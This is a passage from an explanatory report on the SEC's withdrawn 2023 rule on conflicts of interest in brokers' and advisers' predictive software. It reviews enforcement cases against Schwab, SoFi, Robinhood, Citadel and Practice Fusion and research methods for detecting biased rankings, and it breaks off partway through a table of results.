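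Better Markets answered that retail investors tend not to read disclosures, and that those who do often lack the time or background to use them. NASAA took a middle position. It argued that disclosure has never been enough for every conflict, since Regulation Best Interest already makes brokers eliminate sales contests for particular securities. But it also argued that some software favors the firm's products openly enough for a disclosure to describe properly, and it asked the SEC to consider defining which conflicts firms could handle that way. A divided SEC advisory committee recommended something similar in March 2024, with narrower definitions and more emphasis on disclosure (Jim Hamilton Blog, 2024). Better Markets opposed the committee's version because firms understand their software far better than investors do and could word the disclosures to suit themselves.

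NASAA's position seems the most sensible of these, but firms would still have to test even under a generous disclosure option. "We may earn more from some funds than from others" is true of many advisers, and a client who reads it can't tell whether she would have gotten Fund A without that incentive. A useful disclosure might be that the firm's interest changed 3 percent of recommendations, at an average cost of 10 basis points a year, but the firm would have to measure the effect before it could write that.

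### Whether Congress had authorized it

Section 211(h) of the Investment Advisers Act lets the SEC prohibit or restrict "certain sales practices, conflicts of interest, and compensation schemes." Section 15(l) of the Securities Exchange Act, a parallel provision, covers the broker half of the rule. Both come from section 913 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law. Section 913 mainly concerns advice to retail customers.

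The trade groups argued that the SEC could use these provisions only against something that was a sales practice, a conflict of interest and a compensation scheme all at once. This reading is strained, because a city that may restrict "cars, trucks and buses" can restrict any one of them. Their more serious argument was that Congress had authorized rules about recommendations and advice, not about every contact between a firm and an investor. Peirce raised the same doubt about brokers.

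In June 2024, the Fifth Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, interpreted section 211(h) in a case about a different set of rules, for advisers to private funds. The SEC argued that Congress deliberately wrote "investors" there instead of "retail customers." The court thought it unlikely that Congress had switched to a broader group in the middle of a provision about retail investment, and noted that section 913 mentions "retail customers" at least 30 times. It held that section 211(h) applies to retail customers, including prospective ones. The SEC had also relied on section 206(4), which concerns fraud. The court held that the SEC must define a fraudulent practice before prescribing ways to prevent it, and that the agency had largely failed to do so. It threw out all of the private fund rules.

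Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Vacates SEC Private Fund Adviser Rules in Full* (2024) pointed out that the adviser half of the conflicts proposal relied on section 211(h), as the vacated rules had. The National Association of Private Fund Managers (2024) and five other groups asked the SEC to withdraw the proposal, or at least limit it to retail customers. In a letter that August, Better Markets (2024) replied that a decision about private funds was no reason to abandon a rule designed for retail investors. It added that the SEC might still be able to apply the rule to other clients under section 206(4) if it explained how the rule would prevent fraud.

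Better Markets was mostly right about the decision. The broker rule already covered only retail customers, but the adviser rule covered others too, which the court's reading of section 211(h) did not allow. The suggestion about section 206(4) seems unlikely to work, because the SEC counted some accidental biases as conflicts, and it would be hard to present those as fraud.

The court didn't decide whether section 211(h) covers prompts that aren't recommendations. But it read the section in light of the provisions around it, as the trade groups did. So the law was most uncertain for trading apps' prompts, where existing duties were weakest.

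SIFMA also argued that the rule would unjustifiably burden commercial speech. Broughel and Berlau cited former attorney general William Barr and former congresswoman Barbara Comstock, who argued that the government can't restrict truthful communications just because they serve the speaker's interests. This objection is more plausible for notifications than for trades that a robo-adviser makes in a client's account. The SEC withdrew the proposal before any court had to decide the question.

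### What it would have cost

Peirce cited the SEC's estimates that a firm with simple technology would spend 25 hours at first and 12.5 a year after that, while a firm with complex technology would spend 350 hours and then 175. She found these estimates hard to reconcile with the process the SEC described. Broughel and Berlau give the SEC's figures in dollars, at $11,150 and then $5,575 for a firm with simple technology, and $156,100 and then $78,050 for one with complex technology. These match the hourly estimates at a rate of $446 an hour. The SEC expected the rule to cost the whole industry about $461 million at first and $230 million a year after that.

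The hours do look low for complex systems. The initial 350 hours is about nine weeks of work for one person, who would have to find every covered system, test each one, judge the results and write them up. The trade groups said that an online broker releases hundreds of app and website updates a year. If there were 300, the 175 hours would allow 35 minutes for each. The groups exaggerated when they claimed that brokers would have to analyze every code change, because only material modifications required a new test, but someone would still have to decide which changes were material.

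IRI (2023), a trade group for the retirement income industry, and its cosigners called the SEC's economic analysis "lacking in substance." Neither Peirce nor Broughel and Berlau offered an alternative cost estimate. Peirce worried more specifically that small firms would give up useful technology because they couldn't afford the testing. NASAA, which supported the rule, agreed that the burden would fall particularly on smaller firms and asked for at least a year before the rule took effect.

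Broughel and Berlau also complained that the SEC hadn't estimated the benefits. If biased software costs clients 10 basis points a year, as in the Fund B example, the rule would save investors as much as it costs each year by correcting the bias on $230 billion of investments. SIFMA's asset management members together manage more than $45 trillion, though much of that belongs to institutions. If the SEC's cost estimate was ten times too low, the break-even point rises to $2.3 trillion, and the rule is much harder to justify. Either way, whether the rule breaks even depends on how often software steers people into worse choices, which nobody had measured.

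### What it means for software to consider an interest

The trade groups said it was unclear what it means for a technology, rather than a firm, to "take into consideration" the firm's interest. They argued that anything that made a broker more user-friendly could count as a conflict, because it might lead to more trading and fees. They added that investment research that improved clients' returns would also be good for business.

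The meaning is clear enough for an explicit formula, since the score either includes λF or doesn't. The objection is stronger for a trained model, which has no separate term to find. The trade groups were also right that a firm's profiting from its software's choices proves very little. An adviser that charges a percentage of assets earns more when its clients' investments grow, so software designed to serve only the clients would also make the firm richer.

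We can resolve this problem by asking what the robo-adviser would pick if the firm's payoffs changed and the client's stayed the same. Suppose Funds A and B swapped the amounts they pay the firm. At a λ of 0.30, the pick would change from Fund B to Fund A. At 0.25, it would be Fund A before and after the swap, even though the formula still includes the firm's interest. So the comparison clearly defines the effect of the firm's interest, but it can fail to detect that the interest is in the formula.

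It can also miss a bias that the model learned earlier. A model that overestimates Fund B's benefit because it trained on skewed sales records would still pick Fund B after the swap. Whether that model "considers" the firm's interest is debatable, but the client loses the same 10 basis points either way, and the firm could find the error by comparing the model's estimates with the funds' actual performance.

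The trade groups also complained that they couldn't see how neutralizing a conflict differed from eliminating it. The same distinction answers this complaint, because neutralizing a conflict stops the term from having an effect but doesn't remove the term, which elimination would require.

### One factor among thousands

Peirce asked how a firm could ever be comfortable that it had tested enough to find one conflicted factor among thousands, a risk the SEC itself had raised.

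This is a strong objection to the rule. The definition depended on whether a model gives the firm's interest any weight, and no amount of output testing can prove that a complicated model gives it none. The "reasonably should have" standard for overlooked conflicts would have given firms some protection, but it didn't specify when they could stop looking for conflicts.

This objection is weaker against detection in general, because a firm can measure an effect without locating its cause. Suppose a system uses 3,000 inputs, of which 40 come from the firm's sales and revenue records. The firm can run 10,000 past cases with and without those 40. If the recommendations differ in 600 cases, at least one of the 40 affects recommendations, and the firm can check who gained from the difference. If the recommendations never differ, one of the 40 may still be a conflicted factor, but it didn't change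 the outcome in any of those 10,000 cases. The firm needs to test more cases to detect rarer effects.

Peirce's worry still partly holds. A random sample could easily miss a factor that matters only for a few elderly customers with large balances, and there might be an undetected proxy among the other 2,960 inputs. Testing can't give certainty, but financial auditors face a similar limit when they check a sample of a company's invoices, and few people conclude that audits aren't worth doing.

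### Taking inventory and balancing interests

SIFMA told the SEC that firms would often find it impractical, if not impossible, to inventory their technologies and balance their own interests against investors'. The inventory would be long mainly because the definition of covered technology is broad, and a narrower definition would shorten it. Balancing interests is harder because it requires a measure of the user's benefit. That benefit is simple to compare for two nearly identical funds with different fees, but much harder to measure for a news alert, which might lead one customer to sell in a panic and another to get out of a failing company in time.

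The trade groups said firms couldn't possibly analyze every article and alert in this way. But firms could test alerts by type, withholding one type from a random group of customers and comparing that group's trading costs and returns with those of other customers. The SEC, as quoted by Better Markets, had observed that firms can already analyze how well particular features influence investors' behavior. A firm that can measure whether an alert increases trading has much of what it needs to measure whether the alert helps customers. Returns are far noisier than clicks, though, so the firm would need more customers and more time. Some benefits, such as learning about investing, might never show up in the data. This makes balancing the hardest of the three detection problems, since a firm can have clear evidence that its interest changed people's behavior and still not know whether they are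 worse off.

NASAA worried that a firm might use that uncertainty to persuade itself that keeping people on the app is good for them, because investors should spend more time thinking about their investments. It therefore wanted the rule to name increased trading as a conflict that brokers must look for and record. The advantage is that a broker can count trades without deciding what is good for anyone. The rule would also cover some helpful prompts, such as one that gets a nervous saver to buy a first index fund, but the broker could keep those if it reasonably concluded that it wasn't putting its own interests first.

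### Narrower versions

Both sides suggested ways to narrow the rule or change its focus. Broughel and Berlau also list several alternatives that the SEC itself had considered.

| Version | Suggested or considered by | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Cover only broker interactions that aren't recommendations | Uyeda; the SEC considered something similar | Leaves out robo-advisers and the software behind brokers' recommendations |
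| Cover only retail customers | National Association of Private Fund Managers and allies | Leaves out institutions and private fund investors |
| Exempt some technology that uses large data sets, if the firm believes the data don't favor it | SEC | Misses biases that the firm hasn't noticed |
| Allow disclosure for some conflicts | NASAA; the SEC's advisory committee | Lets some conflicts keep affecting choices |
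| Name increased trading as a conflict | NASAA | Catches some helpful prompts |

The exemption for large data sets is the least attractive option. It would work much like a rule limited to inputs that a firm already knows favor it, and the old sales records that led a model to favor Fund B would probably be exempt. Limiting the rule to retail customers would have kept most of the coverage that matters for apps and robo-advisers and removed the clearest legal problem. Uyeda's version would have directly addressed the gap that both sides recognized, but it was the most vulnerable to the unsettled question about the SEC's authority.

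Peirce preferred to issue guidance or hold a roundtable on subjects such as adaptive AI, and to use existing law against bad actors. NASAA had considered a similar approach, in which the SEC would issue guidance, conduct examinations, publish warnings and eventually bring cases. NASAA predicted that this would take years, produce inconsistent results and leave the gaps open.

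## Brokerage and robo-adviser cases, and how each was found out

Regulators used older laws, not the SEC's conflicts rule, to catch some systems that favored the firms running them. Many of these laws prohibit misleading customers, so a case often depended on whether the firm had described its system honestly. The financial firms below all settled without admitting or denying the findings about how their systems treated customers. No court tested those findings, and the loss figures come from the regulators.

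### Choosing a client's investments

Schwab Intelligent Portfolios is a robo-adviser that Charles Schwab advertised as having no advisory fees and no hidden fees. It divides each client's money between funds and cash. From March 2015 to November 2018, the portfolios held between 6 and 29.4 percent in cash, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022). According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients About Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab profited by moving the cash to its affiliated bank, which lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned on the loans and the interest it paid the clients.

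The firm's interest sat in this preset share of cash, not in how the software allocated the rest.

Holding some cash is often sensible because it makes a portfolio less risky. But Schwab's own data showed that under most market conditions, the cash would cause clients to make less money while taking on the same amount of risk. Suppose Schwab holds $1,000 of a client's $10,000 in cash at 1 percent, when that money could have earned 4 percent without making the portfolio riskier. She earns $30 a year less than she could have, and her statement doesn't show the difference as a fee.

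Clients could see the cash in their accounts, but not the internal analyses. Schwab had told them that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash and that the robo-adviser would seek optimal returns. The SEC based its case on the contrast between those statements and what Schwab's analysts had found. Earlier work by SEC examiners who inspected the Schwab companies contributed to the investigation. Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million, made up of about $52 million in profits and interest and a $135 million penalty.

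The 2023 proposal would probably have covered this system, although its definition of a conflict didn't mention affiliates such as the bank.

Clients of the service still have to hold cash. Under Charles Schwab's *Schwab Intelligent Portfolios® Sweep Program*, the bank now sets the interest rate each month to match the yield on a Schwab money market fund, which was 3.21 percent in June 2026. A client therefore loses little by holding her cash at the bank instead of in that fund. But a fair interest rate doesn't establish that her portfolio should contain so much cash.

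A similar case followed in January 2025, when two Wells Fargo advisory firms and Merrill Lynch agreed to pay the SEC a combined $60 million over their handling of clients' uninvested cash. Most advisory clients had only one option, a bank deposit program whose interest rates the firms or their affiliates set. The SEC found that alternatives at times paid almost 4 percentage points more, or close to $400 a year on $10,000. It faulted the firms for lacking adequate policies to consider clients' interests when choosing the options. This is an extreme case of the menu problem, because a single option leaves nothing to optimize. The conflicts rule may not have covered it for that reason, since a fixed default doesn't predict or optimize anything, although the proposed definition also included software that "directs" investment outcomes.

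On April 12, 2019, SoFi Wealth, another robo-adviser, sold other companies' funds from about 20,000 client accounts and used the money to buy two new exchange-traded funds sponsored by its parent company, SoFi. The SEC (2021) found that SoFi Wealth had failed to tell clients that it preferred SoFi's funds to outside ones, that it was using their money to help market SoFi as a brand with a wider range of products, and that it meant to put a large sum into the new funds on their second day of trading to make them more liquid and more attractive to the market.

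Only the first of these resembles the F in the robo-adviser example. A reviewer who searched SoFi's software for fee revenue could easily have missed the other two. A new fund benefits from having money in it even if the fund earns the sponsor nothing at first, and no field in a portfolio program records the value of a successful launch.

The sales had tax consequences for many clients. A client with a $2,000 gain in the old funds and a 15 percent tax rate would have owed $300 that year, a tax she could otherwise have deferred until she chose to sell. SoFi Wealth did not analyze these effects beforehand and had no policies on including its own products in the automated program, according to Regulatory Compliance Watch's *Robo adviser fined $300k tied to conflicts around two proprietary ETFs*. The $300,000 penalty comes to $15 an account, and the SEC's summary of the case gives no total for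 what clients lost.

The SEC also didn't say what prompted the investigation. Clients could see the trades, and anyone with records from a few hundred accounts would have noticed that SoFi replaced outside funds with its own in all of them on the same day. The trades alone couldn't show why, since SoFi might have decided that its funds were better. The evidence that it had other purposes had to come from inside the company.

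Whether the proposed rule would have applied depends on how one describes the system. People apparently decided to switch the funds, and software made the switch in 20,000 accounts. The SEC would probably have treated the whole robo-adviser as the covered technology, because otherwise a firm could have avoided the rule by having an employee edit the fund menu. As with Schwab, though, the direct financial interest belonged to an affiliate, here the parent company.

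### Filling customers' orders

Robinhood's 2020 settlement with the SEC concerned the price customers got after they had decided to trade. A wholesaler that fills a small investor's order usually gives a slightly better price than the best public quote, a benefit called *price improvement*. The wholesaler can also pay the broker for sending the order. Both come out of the wholesaler's profit, so a larger payment to the broker tends to leave less price improvement for the customer.

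Several wholesalers told Robinhood during negotiations in 2016 that higher payments to the broker would mean less price improvement for its customers, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Robinhood Financial, LLC* (2020). At least one explained that large retail brokers typically took 20% of the combined value as payments and left 80% to their customers as price improvement. Robinhood negotiated roughly the reverse, taking about 80% and leaving its customers about 20%. The SEC found that Robinhood had explicitly offered to accept less price improvement for its customers in return for a higher payment rate.

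In 2017, Robinhood built a *smart order router*, an algorithm that sent each order to whichever wholesaler had provided the most price improvement for that stock over the previous 30 days. On that description, the router's λ was zero. Someone who audited only this code would have correctly concluded that it picked the best available wholesaler for the customer.

Robinhood's interest lay in the payment rate and the list of wholesalers. Its router could choose only among firms that had agreed to pay its unusually high rate. When one of them said in mid-2017 that it would pay only a lower rate, Robinhood stopped sending it orders. Even a router that ignores payments can't do much for customers if every wholesaler on its list gives most of the available money to the broker.

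Customers with larger orders lost the most. In March 2019, Robinhood's own analysts compared its results with those of other brokers, which were then charging about $5 a trade.

| Size of order | Robinhood's finding |
|---|---|
| Most orders over 100 shares | Customers would have done better elsewhere, even after paying the commission |
| Over 500 shares | Average order lost more than $15 in price improvement |
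| Over 2,000 shares | Average order lost more than $23 in price improvement |

The SEC estimated that Robinhood's customers lost about $34.1 million in total between October 2016 and June 2019, after subtracting the commissions they would have paid elsewhere. It described this as the loss on "certain" orders, so it is probably not the net effect across all customers. A customer who bought three shares and saved a $5 commission almost certainly came out ahead. An average over all customers could have hidden the harm to those who placed large orders.

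A Robinhood committee met at least monthly to review the prices customers were getting. From October 2016 on, the committee noticed that customers weren't getting much price improvement, but for two years it didn't compare Robinhood with its competitors. In September and October 2018, journalists began asking whether the high payments were hurting customers. Robinhood replied on its website that its execution quality matched or beat that of other major brokers. Staff began gathering data for a comparison that same month and found that most of Robinhood's figures were worse.

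In the blunter March 2019 analysis, the analysts wrote that "no matter how we cut the data," a far smaller share of Robinhood's orders got price improvement than at other brokers. Robinhood kept its own claim on its website until June 2019, when it removed it after SEC examiners raised concerns.

Robinhood had also made it hard for customers to learn about its order-flow payments. These brought in more than 80 percent of its revenue from 2015 to mid-2016 and remained its largest source of revenue after that, but until late 2018 it left them out of the web page explaining how it made money. It told its customer service staff to avoid the subject, and about 150 customers who asked how the company made money got an answer that didn't mention the payments. Robinhood did disclose some information about them in reports required by the SEC, and its customer agreements said that it "may" receive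 them, but disclosures like these can be technically accurate and still nearly useless to customers.

Robinhood paid a $65 million penalty, which the SEC put into a fund for harmed investors. Robinhood also had to hire a consultant to check that it regularly compared its payment rates and its customers' prices with those of other brokers, and that it considered renegotiating when the comparison was unfavorable. This remedy sensibly targets the payment rate, where the firm's interest was, as well as the router. The proposed conflicts rule would not have helped, because it excluded order routing.

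Citadel Securities is a wholesaler that receives orders from brokers and decides whether to fill them itself or look for shares elsewhere. By 2017, it was handling about 35 percent of retail trading volume in US stocks. The SEC (2017) brought a case about two algorithms, FastFill and SmartProvide, that Citadel Securities had used until January 2010.

Both algorithms depended on Citadel having two sources of market prices. One was a public feed that combined the best quotes from every exchange. The other came directly from individual exchanges, arrived a few thousandths of a second sooner, and included orders of fewer than 100 shares, which the public feed left out. The two sometimes showed different best prices.

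FastFill handled an order when a direct feed showed a better price than the public one. Say a customer wanted to buy, the public feed showed shares on offer at $10.01, and a direct feed showed them at $10.00. FastFill immediately sold the customer shares from Citadel's own account, using the $10.01 price. Citadel often improved on that price slightly, but often by less than the full cent. In a small fraction of cases, FastFill also tried to buy at the better price for Citadel at the same moment, and it got at least some of the shares in about 55 percent of those attempts.

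This didn't hurt everybody, because FastFill filled the whole order at one price, even if only a few shares were available at the better price. If 100 shares are on offer at $10.00 and all the others cost $10.02, a customer who wants 100 shares pays $10.01 each and loses $1. A customer who wants 1,000 also pays $10.01 each, or $10,010 in total, and saves $8, since buying in the market would have cost $10,018. The SEC found that many larger orders did better because of FastFill and many smaller ones did worse.

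SmartProvide handled the opposite situation, when the public feed showed the better price. It posted a bid at a lower price, such as $10.00 when the public feed showed $10.01, and waited a maximum of one to five seconds, instead of filling the order at the public price or trying to get that price in the market. About 18 percent of the shares were bought this way, which saved those customers at least a cent a share. Citadel had to try another way to fill the rest, and some customers got a worse price than if it had acted at once. If the saving was exactly a cent a share, customers as a group would have lost money only if the remaining shares did worse by an average of more than about 0.22 cents each. The SEC gave no such average, so the case that SmartProvide was a bad deal for customers is weaker than the case against FastFill.

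The two algorithms handled about 3.4 million orders between June 2008 and January 2010, or 0.6 percent of all orders Citadel received. Citadel gave up $5.2 million in profits, roughly $1.50 for each of those orders, and paid about $1.5 million in interest and a $16 million penalty.

The SEC charged Citadel with misleading its clients, the brokers, by describing a market order as one to buy or sell at the best price "currently available in the marketplace." It did not charge Citadel with giving customers bad prices. The provision the SEC used required it to show only negligence.

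It also didn't say what led it to investigate. The evidence it described was how the algorithms worked, order records, and Citadel's written statements to brokers. Comparing trades with the best price on the public feed, the usual benchmark, would have missed FastFill, because every one of its trades matched or beat that price. The better price was visible only to someone with the direct feeds, so finding the problem required knowing what price data the algorithm had when it made the choice.

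The 2023 proposal wouldn't have covered Citadel's algorithms, because they handled orders and Citadel had no direct communication with the retail customers who placed them.

### Prompting people to trade

On December 16, 2020, the day before the SEC announced its settlement with Robinhood, the Massachusetts Securities Division filed a complaint, *In the Matter of Robinhood Financial, LLC*, about a different part of the company's business. The Division alleged that Robinhood used game-like features to get customers to use the app more often and so trade more. More trades meant more order-flow payments, so trading served as a proxy for revenue.

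Some of the features now seem crude. Digital confetti fell on the screen after a trade. New customers ran a finger across an image of a lottery ticket to reveal a free share of stock. People waiting for a cash management account could move up the list by tapping a picture of a debit card up to 1,000 times a day. The app listed the stocks most popular with other customers, and it sent a notification that began "Can't decide which stocks to buy?" to people who had funded an account but not yet traded.

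The evidence of harm came from trading records. At least 241 customers who had reported no investment experience averaged five or more trades a day. One of them made 12,748 trades in just over six months, or about 92 per trading day. The complaint lists the 25 most active of these customers, who together made 125,790 trades.

These numbers are weak evidence that the app's design caused the trading. If all 241 customers were from Massachusetts, they made up about one in 2,000 of Robinhood's accounts in the state. Any broker that charges no commissions will attract some people who want to trade all day, regardless of its app's design. To show that the prompts mattered, the state would have needed to compare these customers with similar ones who hadn't seen the prompts. Robinhood was in a much better position than the state to make that comparison.

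The case took three years. Robinhood sued to block it and challenged the state's fiduciary rule for brokers, but the state's highest court upheld the rule in 2023. The rule requires brokers to give advice "without regard to" anyone's interest but the customer's. The SEC chose not to use that stricter wording in Regulation Best Interest.

Robinhood settled with the Massachusetts Securities Division for $7.5 million in January 2024 (*In the Matter of Robinhood Financial LLC*, 2024). The settlement covered the app's prompts, a 2021 data breach, trading outages, and careless approval of customers for options trading, so the $7.5 million doesn't measure the harm done by the prompts. Robinhood admitted the facts about the data breach but neither admitted nor denied the facts about the app.

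The state found that Robinhood lacked reasonable procedures for supervising the prompts. Robinhood pointed out that the order doesn't find that the features broke the rules or "negatively influenced customer behavior," as InvestmentNews' *Robinhood to pay $7.5M to settle Massachusetts charges* reported. That is a fair reading, but the order's terms suggest that the state saw the features as a problem. For Massachusetts customers, Robinhood had to give up the confetti, the tapping, the lottery-style features and the general notifications promoting lists of stocks, several of which it had already dropped. It also had to remove emojis from messages about transactions and label its lists as based on Robinhood's own data.

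The conflicts rule would have fit this case best, and the test records it required might have given Massachusetts the evidence the state lacked.

Two other regulators ran experiments to look for that evidence. The first, the Ontario Securities Commission (OSC, 2022), gave 2,430 people $10,000 each in play money to trade stocks on a simulated platform, according to its investor education site, GetSmarterAboutMoney.ca. It randomly assigned them to different versions of the platform, including one that awarded points for buying and selling and another that listed the most-traded stocks. Because the assignment was random, a difference between the groups too large to be chance must come from the feature being tested.

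The OSC reported that the points led people who earned them to make 39 percent more trades. People who saw the list were 14 percent more likely to buy and sell the stocks on it. The second result shows a change in which stocks people traded, not that they traded more.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority published a similar experiment in 2024, in which more than 9,000 people used a mock trading app. Push notifications raised the number of trades by 11 percent, and entries in a prize draw raised it by 12 percent. These features are closer to Robinhood's, since its app sent notifications and gave away stocks by chance. The Ontario list also resembles Robinhood's lists of popular stocks, but neither experiment tested confetti.

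People may well be more careless with play money than with their savings, so the percentages could be too high for a real app. They could also be too low, since a real app can keep prompting for years and learn which prompts work on which customers. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. The experiments don't measure what the extra trades cost, though the OSC notes that frequent trading generally reduces investors' returns.

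Game-like design can also help investors. A third Ontario study tested four features in a simulated trading environment, and all four increased diversification by 3.5 to 4.5 percent, according to TradeInformer's *Canadian regulator's study shows gamification can improve retail investor behaviour*. These effects are much smaller than the one from the points, but they suggest that an app's operator can choose whether the rewards encourage trading or better investing, and that banning games from trading apps would also remove features that help investors. A regulator would do better to ask what behavior the app rewards and whether the firm earns more from that behavior.

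Firms that run trading apps could answer this for their own customers. In its 2024 follow-up, *Gamification Revisited*, the OSC urged them to A/B test such features and measure both good effects, such as diversification, and bad ones, such as high-frequency trading. The SEC's proposal would have led firms to do something similar.

### Paid alerts in medical software

The case with the clearest documentary evidence comes from outside finance. Practice Fusion sold medical records software that showed doctors alerts about a patient's care during a visit. In January 2020, the US Justice Department announced that the company would pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations. Practice Fusion admitted that it had sought and received payments from drug companies to influence these alerts, including nearly $1 million from an opioid maker. The opioid maker's marketing staff helped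 design an alert about managing pain, and Practice Fusion had promoted the deal by pointing to the extra opioid sales it would bring. Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, later pleaded guilty to charges that included making these payments. To a doctor, the alert would have looked like neutral medical advice. No one could have told from a single alert that a drug company had paid for it, but the sales pitch left little doubt. The securities rule wouldn't have applied, but as in the brokerage cases, the operator took money from a third party to change what the software recommended.

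### Where the evidence came from

| Case | Where the firm's interest was | Main evidence | Would the 2023 rule have applied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwab | Preset share of cash | Internal analyses, public statements | Probably |
| Wells Fargo and Merrill Lynch | Single option for uninvested cash | Policies, interest rates | Doubtful |
| SoFi Wealth | List of funds | Trades, missing disclosures | Probably |
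| Robinhood (SEC) | Payment rate, list of wholesalers | Negotiations, internal comparison with rivals | No, order routing |
| Citadel Securities | Rules for filling orders | Workings of the algorithms, order records | No, order handling |
| Robinhood (Massachusetts) | Prompts to trade | App features, trading records | Yes |
| Practice Fusion | Paid alerts | Company records, admissions | No, not securities |

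In all seven cases, the evidence came mainly from documents and records. None of the regulators reported rerunning a system with the firm's payoffs changed to see whether its choices changed. Regulators in Ontario and the UK ran controlled tests, but on simulated apps and not as part of a case.

Two of the six financial cases were about order handling, which the SEC's proposal left to the duty of best execution. The Robinhood case shows that this duty can work, but also that it can work slowly, since customers lost money for more than two and a half years while a committee responsible for checking their prices met every month. Regulators also had the best data on order handling, because they can compare each trade's price with other prices from the same moment. The SEC could put a dollar figure on what Robinhood's customers lost, which Massachusetts could not do for the prompts.

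The best evidence against Schwab and Robinhood was their own analysis. Both had measured the harm to customers but kept telling them something different. A firm that had never measured the harm would have been harder to catch, which gives other firms an incentive not to measure it. The proposal's "reasonably should have" standard would have countered this incentive. Existing law does so less directly, for instance by requiring brokers to review the prices their customers get.

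In all of these cases, people made the important decisions. Someone at Schwab set the cash levels, someone at Robinhood negotiated the rate, and someone at Practice Fusion wrote the sales pitch. Decisions like these leave emails, contracts and minutes behind. A model that learned to prefer the firm's products from old sales data would leave no such trail, and none of these cases involved one. Such models may be rare, but we would expect the same result if they were common and regulators looked mainly at documents.

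## Finding bias in the pattern of outcomes

Researchers, journalists and competitors usually can't demand emails, contracts and internal analyses, as the regulators in these cases could. They see what a system chose and how things turned out, and must infer from this whether the operator's interest affected its choices. How well they can do this depends mostly on how well they can measure what the user would have gained from the options the system didn't choose.

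### When one option is plainly worse

The measurement is easiest when someone picks a *dominated option*, one that is worse for the user than another available option in at least one respect and better in none. No user has a good reason to want it, so an outsider doesn't have to guess the user's preferences.

Such options are rare, but Egan (2014), in *Brokers vs. Retail Investors*, found some among reverse convertible bonds. These bonds pay a fixed rate of interest, but the investor gets back shares instead of her money if the price of a particular stock falls far enough. On June 30, 2008, JPMorgan Chase issued two of these one-year bonds, both tied to Microsoft. They had the same price, and both would convert into shares if Microsoft ever closed below $22.68. One paid 11.25 percent interest and the other 9 percent, but investors bought more than ten times as much of the 9 percent bond.

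The bank pays brokers a fee for selling these bonds and has to disclose it. JPMorgan paid 3.09 percent for selling the worse bond and 2.15 percent for the better one. A client who put $10,000 into the worse bond gave up $225, of which $94 went to her broker and $131 stayed with JPMorgan.

Egan collected data on 3,066 one-year bonds issued in the United States from 2008 to 2012 and found 142 that either dominated another bond or were dominated by one. On average, the better bond paid 1.60 percentage points more interest, the broker earned 1.12 points more for selling the worse one, and investors bought 16 percent more of the worse one.

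Confusion could explain why some people bought the worse bond, but not why it outsold the better one. If clients came across the two bonds at random, those who saw the better one first would buy it, while some of those who saw the worse one first would keep looking, so the better bond should have sold more. Egan concluded that brokers were directing clients toward the bonds that paid the brokers more. He estimated that aligning brokers' incentives with their clients' would raise clients' risk-adjusted returns by 0.8 percentage points, but that clients would still lose money because good bonds are hard to find.

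The method would work just as well on a robo-adviser as on these human brokers, since it needs only the options, the payments and the choices. But Egan's data show how much of each bond investors bought, not which bonds each broker had on offer. Some clients may have ended up with the worse bond because their broker's firm never stocked the better one, in which case the firm's interest may have shaped its selection of bonds and not the broker's advice. The method is also easy to evade. Egan points out that banks could have made the difference less obvious by changing the conversion price or the stock, and often didn't. If JPMorgan had tied the worse bond to Apple's stock, that bond would no longer have been strictly dominated, and the pair would have dropped out of this part of the study.

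### The same order at several brokers

An outsider can also make a clean comparison by buying the same thing in several places. For *The 'Actual Retail Price' of Equity Trades* (2022), Schwarz, Barber and colleagues placed 85,000 simultaneous market orders through six accounts at five brokers. The orders covered 128 stocks and were identical in type, size and timing, according to the Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *Study Details Payment for Order Flow Impact on Equity Purchase Prices* (2022). The average cost of buying and then selling, excluding commissions, ranged across the accounts from 0.07 percent to 0.46 percent, or from $7 to $46 on $10,000 of stock.

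Schwarz and colleagues found that the price gap arose because wholesalers systematically gave different brokers different prices for the same trades. Five of the six accounts sent their orders to the same six wholesalers. Differences in payment for order flow did not explain the gap. Brokers received these payments on four of the six accounts, according to CXO Advisory's *Actual Stock Trading Frictions by Broker* (2022).

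A researcher who had compared only two brokers, one that took payments and one that didn't, might have found a large gap and blamed the payments. InvestmentNews made a similar mistake in its headline, *Free trading costs retail investors $34 billion a year, study says*. The $34 billion is an estimate of what investors would save if the best of the five brokers handled their orders instead of the fourth best. All five offered commission-free trading, so the figure doesn't measure the cost of free trading.

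The study doesn't show that the payments are harmless, though. The 85,000 orders give a very precise measure of each account's costs, but there were only six accounts, so the comparison of payments with prices rests on six data points. The result is also compatible with the SEC's finding that Robinhood had explicitly offered to accept worse prices for its customers in return for higher payments. One broker can do this even if other factors, such as bargaining power, explain most of the differences between brokers.

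The answer may also depend on the product. *Payment for Order Flow And Asset Choice* (Ernst and Spatt, 2022) examines options, the source of most payments for order flow. Options exchanges give trading firms called designated market makers a special role in filling orders, and only some of these firms pay brokers. Retail customers got worse prices from the firms that paid.

Matched orders also have the advantage of comparing one real trade with another. Brokers prefer to compare their prices with the best public quote, which may be too easy to beat. *Price Improvement and Payment for Order Flow* describes a trial in which random stocks were traded at random times through random brokers. Orders sent directly to the market also did significantly better than the official best quote, so a broker that beats the quote may have done nothing special for its customers.

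### Two tests for a biased ranking

Matched purchases can't show which of fifty different books deserved to rank near the top. *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2023) compares two ways to test such a ranking.

The *controls test*, also called conditioning on observables, predicts each product's rank from its price, reviews, past sales and other recorded features. It then checks whether the operator's own products rank higher than predicted. The *outcome test* compares products that the platform gave the same rank. If Amazon's own ebook sells half as many copies in tenth place as other ebooks do there, Amazon probably ranked it higher than it deserved.

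Reimers and Waldfogel ran both tests on three platforms. On Amazon, they looked at a daily page of about 50 discounted ebooks, of which Amazon had published about a sixth. Expedia owns no hotels, so they tested whether it treated chain hotels differently. Spotify makes no music, but the major record labels own stakes in it, so they tested whether its playlists of new songs favored those labels.

| Products tested | Controls test | Outcome test |
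|---|---|---|
| Amazon's own ebooks | 5.2 places too high | 42.9 places too high |
| Chain hotels on Expedia | 0.57 places too low | 1.77 places too low |
| Major-label songs on Spotify | 1.2 places too high | 4.2 places too low |

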